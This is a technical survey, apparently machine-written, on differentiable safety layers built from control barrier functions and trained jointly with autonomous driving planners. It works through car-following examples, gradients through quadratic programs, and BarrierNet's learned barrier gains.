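# Differentiable safety layers trained jointly with driving planners

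## Driving planners, safety filters and control barrier functions

A differentiable safety layer is a small optimization problem at the output of a neural network that drives a vehicle. The network proposes a command, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. The layer computes the nearest command that meets a safety condition, and the vehicle carries out that command. Unlike most safety checks, the layer has an output that is differentiable with respect to its input, so engineers can train the network with the layer in place and pass gradients through it.

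The learned part of the system is the *driving planner*, which turns observations (camera images, the car's own speed, a route) into a trajectory or into steering and acceleration commands. The command it hands to the safety layer is the *proposal*, which many papers call the reference or nominal control. The command the layer sends to the vehicle is the *executed control*, and a time step at which the two differ is an *intervention*. Interventions raise the hard question about these layers, because one planner may need correcting at every bend while another has learned to propose safe commands by itself, yet with the layer on, both cars may be equally safe and look the same from outside. The difference may matter a great deal if the layer is switched off or its settings change.

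### What a planner outputs and how it learns

The earliest neural driving systems mapped a camera image straight to a steering angle. Later planners produce richer outputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists steering and throttle, waypoints, whole trajectories, probability distributions over trajectories and discrete action tokens, and finds that trajectories have become the dominant choice in research. A trajectory is easier to inspect than a steering command because software can test it for collisions or for leaving the drivable area before the car moves, whereas the effect of a steering command depends on the car's speed.

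A planner can produce a trajectory by predicting commands. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model that predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 future steps, a tenth of a second apart. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts these into positions and headings. The developers had first trained the network on positions directly, but found that sensor noise interfered. The choice of output matters for safety layers because the filters below act on commands. They can use a planner's accelerations directly as a proposal, whereas positions must first be converted into commands, for example by a tracking controller.

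Most planners learn by *imitation*: training adjusts the network to match what a human or other expert driver did in the same situation. Logs of human driving are abundant. The best-known weakness is covariate shift, in which the planner makes a small error, arrives in a state that the expert seldom visited, and errs more there. Guan and colleagues point out a subtler problem: a logged trajectory records one driver's choice on one occasion, when other choices may have been just as good. A plain distance loss also does not account for danger, so it penalizes a thirty-centimetre error towards a cyclist the same as one away from the cyclist.

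*Reinforcement learning* lets the planner act, usually in a simulator, and scores what happens. At each step k the planner observes a state x, chooses an action u and receives a reward r(x, u). Training raises the expected value of the discounted sum Σ γᵏ r(x, u), where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The planner experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, which doesn't happen with imitation alone. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that this often takes millions of interactions, that the planner has collisions along the way, and that the reward has to combine safety, comfort, progress and legality in one number. They see reinforcement learning as a way to refine a planner that can already drive. Alpamayo-R1 uses it this way, with supervised training first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

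Neither method sets a hard limit on what the planner may output. A penalty for collisions only makes them rarer in training. This is why a separate component that makes the final decision is appealing. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses one on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model, trained partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, that produces trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. Neither post gives the equations, but the academic literature does for its own filters, and most of the filters for driving planners covered here are based on the control barrier function.

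### Safe sets and the barrier condition

The theory starts from a model of how the vehicle moves. Let x be the state (speeds, distances, angles) and u the control. The usual assumption is that the dynamics are *control-affine*:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f describes how the state changes when the control is zero, and g describes how the control affects that change. The control may be multiplied by anything that depends on the state, but it can't appear squared or inside a sine. Simple car models often have this form. *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one whose state is sideways velocity and rate of turn, and whose controls are the steering angles of the front and rear wheels.

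A function b(x) measures how much safety is left in state x. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on the edge and negative outside, so the *safe set* is every state with b(x) ≥ 0. A controller makes this set *forward invariant* if a vehicle that starts inside it never leaves. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as forward invariance. This is stricter than requiring that nothing has gone wrong yet, because a forward invariant set that excludes crashes must also exclude every state from which a crash is unavoidable.

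In the 1940s, Mitio Nagumo showed that to keep b from going negative, a controller must ensure that b is not falling whenever b = 0. This condition is correct but awkward to build on, because it doesn't constrain the controller until the vehicle has reached the edge of the safe set. Some later methods required that b never fall at all, which would prevent a car from ever closing the gap to the car ahead, however large the gap.

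The modern condition sits in between. The function b is a *control barrier function* (CBF) if, at every state in the region of interest, some available control u satisfies

ḃ(x, u) ≥ −α(b(x))

where ḃ is the rate of change of b along the motion, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(b) = p·b with a positive constant p, the *barrier gain*, and the condition becomes ḃ ≥ −p·b. With plenty of margin, b may fall quickly. As the margin shrinks, so does the permitted rate of fall, and at b = 0 the condition reduces to Nagumo's. If the controller uses up the whole allowance, b decays as b(0)·e^(−pt), which gets ever closer to zero without crossing it.

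Ames and colleagues state as a theorem that, if the gradient of b does not vanish on the edge of the safe set, any controller that meets the condition and whose output varies smoothly enough with the state (Lipschitz continuity) makes the set forward invariant. If noise or a modelling error pushes the vehicle out of the set, b is negative, so −p·b is positive and the condition forces b to rise again. Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded and some Lipschitz continuous controller can keep the vehicle inside it, then b is a control barrier function for some choice of α, so the condition does not rule out any such set.

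A larger barrier gain p loosens the constraint because it lets b fall faster, as Xiong and colleagues explicitly note. Readers might expect a higher gain to mean more caution, since in much of control engineering it means a stronger reaction.

### The filter as a quadratic program

The rate of change of b works out as

ḃ = ∇b·f(x) + ∇b·g(x)u

where ∇b is the gradient of b. At a given moment the vehicle knows its state, or at least has an estimate of it, so everything here is a number except u. The barrier condition is therefore a linear inequality in the control. A *safety filter* takes the proposal and changes it as little as possible so that the inequality holds:

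minimize ½‖u − u_prop‖² over u

subject to ∇b·f(x) + ∇b·g(x)u ≥ −p·b(x)

A problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is a *quadratic program* (QP), and computers can solve small ones fast enough to do so at every time step. Engineers used this method on cars and car models well before anyone trained a planner through it. For example, *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) describes how such a program turns a desired but possibly unsafe controller into a safe one.

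With a single constraint and no limits on the control, the solution needs no solver. Write the constraint as a·u ≥ c, with a = ∇b·g(x) and c = −p·b − ∇b·f(x). If the proposal satisfies it, the filter returns the proposal unchanged. If not, the filter returns

u* = u_prop + (c − a·u_prop)·a/‖a‖²

Geometrically, the allowed controls fill one side of a flat boundary, and the filter moves the proposal perpendicularly onto that boundary. The constraint then holds with equality, and engineers call it *active*.

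Real filters have more constraints, so they use a numerical solver. The program of Xiong and colleagues has 14 unknowns at each step, of which two are the steering angles and twelve are slack variables. The slack variables let the program violate a tyre-force or handling constraint, with a large penalty, when it cannot satisfy all the constraints at once.

The filter minimizes only the correction at the present instant, even when a slightly larger correction now might spare the car a much larger one a second later. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to learn parts of the program from data, since solving each moment's program optimally is generally suboptimal over the whole trip.

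### A car-following example

When one car follows another in the same lane, a common safety rule sets a minimum time headway, which is the time the follower would need to cover the gap at its current speed. The standard figure in this literature is 1.8 seconds. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) traces it to the "half the speedometer" rule of thumb, which says the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. At one metre per second, or 3.6 km/h, the minimum gap is 1.8 metres, which the follower would cover in 1.8 seconds.

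The barrier is then the distance to spare:

b = gap − 1.8 × own speed

Let the follower drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the leader at a steady 16 m/s, and the gap be 40 m. The rule requires 36 m, so b = 4 m. The control u is the follower's acceleration. The gap changes at the rate of the speed difference, 16 − 20 = −4 m/s, and each unit of acceleration uses up a further 1.8 m/s of margin, so

ḃ = (16 − 20) − 1.8u

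Setting this against the barrier condition ḃ ≥ −p·b and solving for u gives

u ≤ (16 − 20 + 4p)/1.8

With p = 1 per second the right-hand side is zero. The car may hold its speed or brake, but it may not accelerate. If the planner proposes +1 m/s², the filter cuts this to 0. If it proposes −0.5 m/s², the filter leaves it alone. (The same constraint appears in Xiao and colleagues, who print the two speeds in the opposite order; the order here is the one that follows from differentiating b.)

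If the planner keeps outputting +1 m/s², the constraint stays active and b shrinks as 4e^(−t). The bound on acceleration immediately drops below zero, because the gap is still closing and the margin is shrinking. Braking peaks at about 1.1 m/s² after some 1.3 seconds, then eases off. The car settles towards 16 m/s with a gap of 28.8 m, exactly 1.8 seconds behind the leader.

At the same instant, lowering the gain to p = 0.5 changes the bound to (−4 + 2)/1.8, or about −1.1 m/s², so the car already has to brake. With p = 2, the bound is about +2.2 m/s², so the proposal of +1 m/s² passes unchanged. The table compares the three settings. Its last two columns assume that the car approaches from farther back while the planner proposes to hold 20 m/s throughout.

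| Barrier gain p (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at a 40 m gap | Gap at which braking starts | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.1 m/s² | 44 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 1 | 0 | 40 m | 1.1 m/s² |
| 2 | +2.2 m/s² | 38 m | 1.4 m/s² |

The gap closes at 4 m/s, so halving the gain from 1 to 0.5 makes the car brake one second earlier and more gently. All three settings satisfy the same headway rule and end at the same following distance. The gain changes only how the car approaches that distance, which makes it tempting to tune the gain, or learn it from data, without changing the definition of safety.

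The example leaves out the limits of the brakes. Ames and colleagues had the same problem in their cruise-control simulation, in which a car with a target speed of 22 m/s starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a lead car travelling at 10 m/s. The car obeyed the headway rule throughout, but the filter commanded accelerations outside the usual comfort range because the program did not bound the wheel force. They then designed a barrier that accounts for limits on that force.

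The headway barrier includes the car's own speed, so acceleration appears in the first derivative of b. The number of differentiations needed before the control appears is the *relative degree*, which is one here. If the requirement is instead that the gap never fall below 5 m, then b = gap − 5, and its first derivative is just the speed difference. Acceleration appears only in the second derivative, so the relative degree is two, and the filter cannot use the ordinary barrier condition to limit acceleration. The same problem arises when steering a wheeled robot around a round obstacle.

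A *high-order CBF* gets around it by stacking conditions. In the notation of Xiao and colleagues, and with linear functions for α, one sets ψ₀ = b and ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + p₁ψ₀, and then requires ψ̇₁ + p₂ψ₁ ≥ 0, which does contain the control. For the 5 m rule and a leader at constant speed this comes to

u ≤ (p₁ + p₂)(lead speed − own speed) + p₁p₂(gap − 5)

With the speeds and gap from before and both gains at 0.2, the limit is −0.2 m/s², which is gentle braking. The guarantee now requires both b and ψ₁ to be non-negative at the start. A car that is 10 m behind its leader and closing at 15 m/s satisfies b ≥ 0, but with these gains it is already outside the set to which the guarantee applies.

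### Three ways to combine a filter with training

The filter described so far does the same computation whether the proposed action comes from a neural network, a hand-written controller or a human driver. But a learned planner's proposals may depend a good deal on whether the filter was present during training.

The simplest arrangement is to train the planner alone and add the filter afterwards. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes two families of filters that can be added to a learned controller. CBF shields enforce a barrier condition. Predictive safety filters replace the planner's output with the closest command that a model-based controller can certify as safe. An added filter works with any planner, including one that can't be retrained. But the planner was trained with its commands carried out unchanged, and the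 filter now alters some of them. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn that a filter can substantially change the behaviour of a controller that was stable without it. The filtered system may circle endlessly or come to rest at an unintended point. They propose optimizing the controller and the filter together, and work out how to do this for linear systems.

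A filter can also run during training without being differentiated. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) does this for navigation tasks and a humanoid robot, not for cars. In simulation, the learned policy proposes a velocity, a closed-form filter corrects it, and the robot carries out the corrected velocity. The reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy from the resulting reward, which includes a safety term. The algorithm needs no derivatives of the filter because it treats the filter as part of the environment. The aim is to deploy the policy without the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues argue that a filter used only at deployment can't be removed, and that "the learned policy may never internalize the constraint".

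In the remaining arrangement, the safety layer proper, the quadratic program is part of the network and gradients pass through its solution. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) describes such layers as a promising bridge between classical safety-critical control and learning, but considers their efficient and reliable integration an open challenge. In BarrierNet, the network supplies both the proposed control and the barrier gain, and the training loss compares the executed control with an expert controller's. Xiong and colleagues extend this to a sequence of ten steering commands, which the planner proposes and the layer corrects in order. Each corrected command changes the car's predicted motion and therefore the constraints on the next command, so a correction at the first step can influence what the planner learns about the tenth. They object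 to separate filters because modifying commands independently of learning may reduce performance on the driving task.

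## How a network is trained through a safety layer

A neural network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from what the engineers want. Training uses *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the loss through the network to compute how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This calculation requires knowing how each layer's output would change if its input changed slightly. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, that matrix gives the change. A safety layer's output is the solution of a quadratic program, and that solution usually has no simple formula when there are several constraints.

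A solver improves its solution over many iterations, so one option is to treat each iteration as another layer and backpropagate through all of them. In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter (2017) object that this makes the network much larger, and that the steps a solver takes to respect constraints may be hard to differentiate. They instead use *implicit differentiation*, which starts from the equations that the solution satisfies and calculates how the solution must change to keep satisfying them when the layer's inputs change, regardless of the steps the solver took.

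### The forward pass

The forward pass solves the filter's quadratic program for the current proposal and state. With several constraints it is convenient to stack them as Gu ≤ h, with one row of G and one entry of h for each. (The barrier condition a·u ≥ c becomes a row −a with the limit −c.) The program is then

minimize ½‖u − u_prop‖² over u, subject to Gu ≤ h

Along with the executed control u*, the solver returns a *Lagrange multiplier* λᵢ for each constraint. The multiplier is zero if the constraint has no influence on the solution. If it is positive, it gives the rate at which the cost of the correction would rise if someone tightened that constraint slightly. The solution satisfies two sets of equations:

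u* − u_prop + Gᵀλ = 0

λᵢ(Gᵢu* − hᵢ) = 0 for every constraint i

Under the first condition, the correction is a combination of the constraints' normal vectors, weighted by the multipliers. The second requires each constraint to have a zero multiplier or hold with equality. Together with Gu* ≤ h and λ ≥ 0, these are the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker* (KKT) conditions. For this kind of program, any command that satisfies them is the solution.

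### The backward pass

Now let the proposal change by a small amount du_prop and the limits by dh. The solution and the multipliers shift by du and dλ. Differentiating the two sets of equations, with G held constant, gives a linear system:

```
[   I         Gᵀ      ] [ du ]   [ du_prop ]
[ D(λ)G   D(Gu* − h)  ] [ dλ ] = [ D(λ)dh  ]
```

D(·) is a diagonal matrix with the given vector on its diagonal. After the forward pass, every entry of the matrix on the left is known, so a computer can solve for du directly.

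Training needs even less than this, because it only needs the derivatives of a single number, the loss ℓ. If v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the executed control, one solve with the transposed matrix is enough:

```
[ I     GᵀD(λ)     ] [ d_u ]   [ v ]
[ G   D(Gu* − h)   ] [ d_λ ] = [ 0 ]
```

The gradient with respect to the proposal is d_u, which backpropagation passes to the planner. The gradient with respect to the limits is D(λ)d_λ. The limits contain the barrier gain p in the term p·b, so the chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to p. Xiao and colleagues train BarrierNet this way, but the linear system they print is missing a minus sign, and implementing it as printed would reverse every gradient.

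Amos and Kolter solve the forward problem with an interior-point method, which factorizes nearly the same matrix at every iteration. The backward pass can reuse the last factorization. Factorizing takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix size, while reusing the result takes time proportional to the square, so computing the gradients takes almost no time compared with the solve.

### Which part of the gradient disappears

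With a single barrier constraint a·u ≥ c, one can solve the system by hand. If the constraint is inactive, its multiplier is zero and stays zero under a small change, so du = du_prop. The matrix of derivatives, or *Jacobian*, is then the identity, so the gradient reaches the planner unchanged.

If the constraint is active, the executed control has to stay on the boundary, which means a·du = 0. The first KKT equation allows du to differ from du_prop only by a multiple of a. Just one choice meets both requirements:

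du = (I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²) du_prop

This matrix deletes whatever part of a vector is parallel to a and leaves the rest alone.

Take a command with two components, acceleration and steering, each scaled to a comparable range, and let the constraint be

0.6 × acceleration + 0.8 × steering ≤ 1

The planner proposes (2, 1), for which the left-hand side is 2. The layer subtracts (0.6, 0.8), so the car executes (1.4, 0.2), which lies on the boundary. The expert chose (0.4, −0.3), well inside the limit. If the loss is half the squared distance between the executed control and the expert's, then v = (1.0, 0.5), and both components of the executed control should decrease to bring it closer to the expert's.

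But v is the sum of (0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to the boundary, and (0.4, −0.3), which runs along it. The Jacobian is

```
[  0.64   −0.48 ]
[ −0.48    0.36 ]
```

and multiplying it by v gives (0.4, −0.3). Only the part along the boundary reaches the planner. After the update the planner proposes less acceleration and *more* steering, even though the expert steered less.

If training adjusted this one proposal and nothing else, the executed control would slide along the boundary to (1.0, 0.5), the point there closest to the expert's command, and then stop. What remains of the gradient at that point is (0.6, 0.8), and the layer deletes all of it. The expert's command was safe and the layer would have let it through unchanged, but the gradient doesn't lead there. (In a real network, many situations share the same weights, so updates from other situations may still move the proposal.)

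Moving an unsafe proposal straight towards or away from the boundary doesn't change what the car does, so the loss on the executed control gives no gradient in that direction. For example, the safety layer turns both (2, 1) and (2.6, 1.8) into (1.4, 0.2). *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. It gets worse as more constraints become active, because each independent constraint removes another direction from the gradient. At a corner where two constraints meet, a two-dimensional command receives no gradient. The planner can therefore keep proposing unsafe commands without being corrected by this loss.

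If the barrier gain p is trainable, it receives the gradient component that the proposal loses, scaled by b/‖a‖. This is because the derivative of the closed-form solution with respect to p is −b·a/‖a‖², a vector perpendicular to the boundary. At the edge of the safe set, b is zero, so the gain gets no gradient either.

All of this assumes that the training algorithm uses the layer's derivatives, which some algorithms don't. In imitation learning, v comes from comparing the executed control with the expert's. In reinforcement learning with a deterministic policy, it comes from a *critic*, a second network that estimates the future reward of an action. Other algorithms use a stochastic policy, which draws the proposal at random from a probability distribution that the network outputs. Markgraf and colleagues prove that for algorithms such as A2C, which combine a stochastic policy with a critic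 that rates states rather than actions, the updates are identical whether the safety layer is treated as part of the policy or as part of the simulated environment. Making the layer differentiable therefore doesn't change training with these algorithms.

### The car-following example again

In the earlier example, with 4 m to spare under the headway rule, the filter limits the follower's acceleration to (−4 + 4p)/1.8. There is only one control and one constraint, so the layer comes down to taking the smaller of two numbers:

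u* = min(u_prop, (−4 + 4p)/1.8)

When the bound is active, the derivative of the layer's output is 0 with respect to the proposal and 4/1.8, or about 2.2, with respect to the gain. Raising the gain by 0.1 therefore lets the car accelerate by 0.22 m/s² more. The table shows three proposals with p = 1, which puts the bound at zero.

| Proposal (m/s²) | Executed control (m/s²) | Multiplier | Derivative with respect to proposal | Derivative with respect to gain |
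|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 2.2 |
| +3 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 2.2 |

Suppose the planner proposes +1 m/s² where a human driver braked gently, at −0.5 m/s². The executed control is 0, so v = 0.5. The proposal receives a gradient of zero. The gain receives 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1, so training lowers it. At p = 0.775 the bound is −0.5 m/s², and the car brakes as the human did. The loss on this example is then zero, but the planner still proposes to accelerate. With a fixed gain, training on this example would have changed neither the proposal nor the executed control.

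The derivative is undefined when the proposal is exactly 0, because lowering the proposal slightly changes the executed control and raising it doesn't. The ReLU, max(0, x), a standard component of neural networks, has the same kind of corner, and it causes little trouble there. Amos and Kolter prove that such points form a set of measure zero for programs with a strictly convex cost and no redundant equality constraints.

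If a slack variable lets the program violate the headway condition by an amount s, with a penalty of ½Ws², the derivative with respect to the proposal becomes 1/(1 + 1.8²W) instead of zero. With W = 1 it is 0.24, which gives the planner a usable signal but makes the constraint very soft. Xiong and colleagues set their slack penalties to 10⁴, which would leave a derivative of about 0.00003 in the car-following example.

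### Other ways to build the layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, build a layer on the formula for a single constraint, which needs no solver. They have no equations for the system either, so before reinforcement learning begins, they record 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and train a network to predict how an action will change a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall. The prediction is linear in the action, so it supplies the normal vector a. The layer, which takes three lines of code, computes each constraint's multiplier as if that constraint were the only one, then corrects the action for the constraint with the largest multiplier.

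The drawback is that the layer assumes at most one constraint is active at a time. Suppose both components of a command must be at most zero and the planner proposes (2, 1). The layer corrects for the first constraint and returns (0, 1), which still violates the second. Dalal and colleagues found the assumption reasonable in their simulated tasks, where an object moves around a bounded region and is normally closest to one wall. Corners caused no problems in these tasks. They also suggest merging constraints, for instance by treating the smaller of two distances as one safety signal. The assumption looks harder to defend on a road, where a car may have to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, stay in its lane and respect a tyre-force limit at the same moment.

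OptLayer, which Pham and colleagues presented in 2018, makes no such assumption. It runs a full quadratic-program solver like Amos and Kolter's in every forward pass, with constraints that engineers wrote by hand for a robot arm. Dalal and colleagues criticized it as slow and difficult to implement. Its training rule is also unusual. As Markgraf and colleagues describe it, each round makes one update based on the unsafe proposal, with a penalty, and then a second based on the executed control. The first update can push the proposal in the direction that the projection removes.

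In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues extended implicit differentiation from quadratic programs to a much wider class of convex problems. Their software, cvxpylayers, computes the derivatives automatically. This is useful when the safety condition is more complicated than a few linear inequalities. In three of the four tasks of Markgraf and colleagues, for example, the safety constraint requires one set to lie inside another.

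#### Mapping into the interior

*Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) stretches the range of the network's outputs to fill the set of safe controls, which avoids projection. The network's final activation keeps each component of the output between −1 and 1, so the output lies in a box. The layer then solves a linear program to find the centre of the largest ball that fits in the safe set. Finally, a *gauge map* scales the box outward from that centre, by a different factor in each direction, until its boundary matches that of the safe set.

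In the car-following example, let the brakes allow at most 6 m/s² of deceleration, so that the safe accelerations run from −6 to 0. The centre is −3, and the layer turns an output y into −3 + 3y. The derivative is 3 everywhere. Different outputs always give different accelerations, so there is no aliasing. (The gradient can still become small near the boundary, because an activation that confines the output to the box flattens out towards its ends.)

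For a driving planner, though, this approach makes the network's output a position within the safe range instead of an acceleration. An output of 0.5 stands for −1.5 m/s² here, but on an emptier road, where the safe range might be −6 to +2 m/s², it would stand for 0. There is therefore no proposed acceleration to compare with the executed control, and no intervention to count. For the same reason, no one could switch the layer off and send the raw output to the car.

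#### Programs chained through time

The layers so far correct one command at a time. In the ten-command sequence of Xiong and colleagues, a simple vehicle model links each quadratic program to the next by predicting the state after each correction:

x_(j+1) = x_j + Δt·[f(x_j) + g·u*_j]

A steering-rate limit also ties each command to the one before. The derivative of the second executed command with respect to the first proposal is therefore a product. Its factors describe how the first proposal affects the first executed command, how that command affects the next state and the steering-rate limit, and how those affect the second solution. If the first program has an active constraint, the first factor is a projection like the one above (or nearly so if the constraint has slack), and part of the gradient is lost before reaching any later step.

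It is unclear how much differentiating through the quadratic programs contributes to training. In their reference configuration, Xiong and colleagues fix the barrier gains and other safety parameters and give zero weight to the loss that compares the corrected sequence with the expert's. The only other loss that sends gradients through the quadratic programs is a penalty on the slack variables. Its weight is 10⁻⁷, while the two main imitation losses have weights of 1 and 2, although these weights are not directly comparable because some of the slacks are forces and can be large. The planner learns about the layer mostly through a separate loss, which applies when its proposed steering carries more predicted risk than the expert's by a set margin. This loss pulls the proposal towards the corrected command and treats that command as a fixed target, so a non-differentiable filter would work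 just as well for this purpose.

### What the layers cost

Solver speed matters both in the car, where the layer must produce its output before the next command is due, and in training, where it runs for every example. The table gives figures from several papers, but the hardware and tasks differ between papers, so only figures from the same paper are comparable.

| Source | Task and layer | Reported cost |
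|---|---|---|
| Amos and Kolter | Random quadratic programs with 100 variables and 100 constraints | 0.18 s for a batch of 128 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Simulated traffic merging, quadratic program with one control | Under 0.01 s per step |
| Yang, Chen and colleagues | Simulated cruise control, quadratic program | 11.0 s of training per epoch |
| Yang, Chen and colleagues | Same task, gauge map | 8.3 s of training per epoch |
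| Yang, Chen and colleagues | Same task, no layer | 0.03 s of training per epoch |
| Markgraf and colleagues | Four simulated control tasks, cvxpylayers | 3 to 12 times the computation time of a filter left in the environment |

Amos and Kolter warn that their solver's running time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, and put the practical limit at somewhat under 1,000 dimensions. This is probably too pessimistic for safety layers, because a vehicle has few controls even when it must obey many constraints. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) takes advantage of this. At each step, its method simulates a backup manoeuvre that would bring the system to safety, and imposes the safety condition at 101 points along it. For a simulated drone that must stay below a ceiling, this gives 110 constraints on only four controls. With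 M constraints and m controls, each iteration of a suitable solver takes time proportional to Mm² + m³, so the time grows only linearly with M.

Yun and colleagues tested this by adding two walls alongside the ceiling, which raised the number of constraints to 312. The time per decision rose from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds, and the main training phase from 12.75 to 14.38 hours on one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. In a simpler lane-keeping task with a simulated wheeled vehicle, a decision took 0.34 milliseconds and training took 4.35 hours. The training times cover all of the reinforcement learning in that phase, so they don't show how much time the layer adds.

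At these speeds, the layer should run easily in a car. A planner that issues a command every tenth of a second would spend less than one per cent of that time on the slowest of the three. It is unclear whether the chained design is fast enough, because it needs ten solves in a row, and Xiong and colleagues give no running time and leave real-time use to future work. The layer can slow training severely. In the cruise-control task of Yang, Chen and colleagues, an epoch with the quadratic program took more than 300 times as long as one without any layer, and the gauge map cut that time by only about a quarter.

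## Learned barrier parameters: BarrierNet

In an ordinary safety filter, an engineer chooses the barrier gain once, and the filter applies it at every speed and in all traffic. In BarrierNet, which Xiao, Hasani and colleagues proposed in 2021, the neural network outputs the gain, so the gain can change with what the vehicle observes. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which applies BarrierNet to a camera-guided car, points out that earlier methods with time-varying gains required someone to design extra dynamics for each gain. BarrierNet instead learns the gains by gradient descent along with the rest of the network.

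Others had a similar idea at about the same time. *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) also makes the filter's quadratic program a trainable layer, because a program tuned by hand for one environment may not suit another. Its tests use simple simulated systems moving in a plane. The BarrierNet preprint covers simulated traffic merging and robot navigation in two and three dimensions. The 2023 journal version, by Xiao, Wang, Hasani and four colleagues, adds vision-based driving and physical experiments.

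### What the network sets

Let z be the observation, which may be a camera image, a laser scan or simply the vehicle's state. From z, the network computes a matrix H(z), a vector F(z) and one positive gain pᵢ(z) for each level of the barrier condition. The layer then solves

minimize ½uᵀH(z)u + F(z)ᵀu over u, subject to the barrier constraints

The proposal, u_prop, is −H⁻¹F, the solution without any constraints. Apart from a constant, the objective equals ½(u − u_prop)ᵀH(u − u_prop), which reduces to the ordinary filter's squared distance when H is the identity matrix. Other choices of H change how the correction is shared between the controls. In the earlier example, the limit was 0.6 × acceleration + 0.8 × steering ≤ 1, and the filter turned the proposal (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2), mostly by changing the steering. If H weights a change in steering four times as heavily as the same change in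 acceleration, the layer returns about (0.85, 0.62), which also meets the limit, but mostly by reducing the acceleration.

The gains enter through the stack of conditions for a high-order barrier function. With m as the relative degree, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues define

ψ₀ = b(x)

ψᵢ = ψ̇ᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ(z)·αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, m

and require ψ_m ≥ 0. Only the last function in the stack contains the control. Written out, the constraint is

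L_f^m b + (L_g L_f^(m−1) b)·u + O(b, z) + p_m(z)·α_m(ψ_(m−1)) ≥ 0

where L_f and L_g stand for differentiation along f and g, and O collects the lower-order terms. As with fixed gains, the constraint is linear in the control.

For the headway rule m is 1, and the acceleration limit from the car-following example becomes

u ≤ (lead speed − own speed + p₁(z)·b)/1.8

The network sets only the gain, and the engineer's function b still defines the required headway.

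### Why a fixed gain is conservative

Solving the same inequality for the gain shows what it takes to let an expert's acceleration u_e through unchanged:

p₁ ≥ (own speed − lead speed + 1.8u_e)/b

In the earlier example, the follower travels at 20 m/s behind a leader at 16 m/s. If the expert holds its speed until the gap has shrunk to 38 m, the gain must be large enough to allow this: at least 1 at a gap of 40 m, where the margin is 4 m, and at least 2 at 38 m, where the margin is 2 m. A layer with a fixed gain of 1 would start braking at 40 m, half a second before the expert, whatever the planner proposes.

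Fixing the gain at 2, or at whatever value the boldest manoeuvre in the data requires, would loosen the constraint everywhere. In situations where the expert had slowed down early, the layer would then correct a poor proposal later and with harder braking. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in similar terms: a fixed gain sets the same decay rate however far the system is from danger, so it restricts the system unnecessarily. A gain that depends on z can be 1 in one situation and 2 in another.

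When the gain is variable, training can also match the expert by changing the gain. In the example of the human driver who braked gently, lowering the gain made the executed control match the expert's even though the proposal did not improve.

### The safety theorem

BarrierNet's guarantee mainly requires that every gain be positive and continuously differentiable, and that the vehicle start with ψ₀, …, ψ_(m−1) all non-negative. Any Lipschitz continuous control that satisfies the layer's constraint then keeps b(x) ≥ 0 from that point on.

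The proof applies the existing theorem for high-order barrier conditions. The constraint with learned gains is still such a condition because multiplying αᵢ by a positive number leaves it strictly increasing and zero at zero. When ψ_(m−1) reaches zero, the term containing the gain p_m vanishes, whatever value the network outputs for p_m, and the rest of the constraint requires ψ_(m−1) not to fall. So ψ_(m−1) never becomes negative. By definition, this means that ψ_(m−2) satisfies its own barrier condition with gain p_(m−1), and the same argument repeats at each lower level down to b.

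With one level and a linear α, the result follows from a single integration. If ḃ ≥ −p(t)·b at all times, then

b(t) ≥ b(0)·exp(−∫₀ᵗ p(s) ds)

and the right-hand side stays positive for any finite gain, however much the gain moves about. The argument never mentions training, so the theorem covers a network with random weights as well as a trained one. It does assume an exact model, a known state, continuous control and a program that always has a solution, and these are harder to come by in a real car.

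### How training works

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues use imitation learning. The expert is a *nominal controller*, often an optimizer that has plenty of time to work out good commands offline. For each recorded observation, training proceeds as follows:

1. The network computes H, F and the gains from z.
2. The layer builds the barrier constraints from the current state and these gains, then solves the quadratic program.
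3. The loss compares the executed control with the expert's, for example by squared error.
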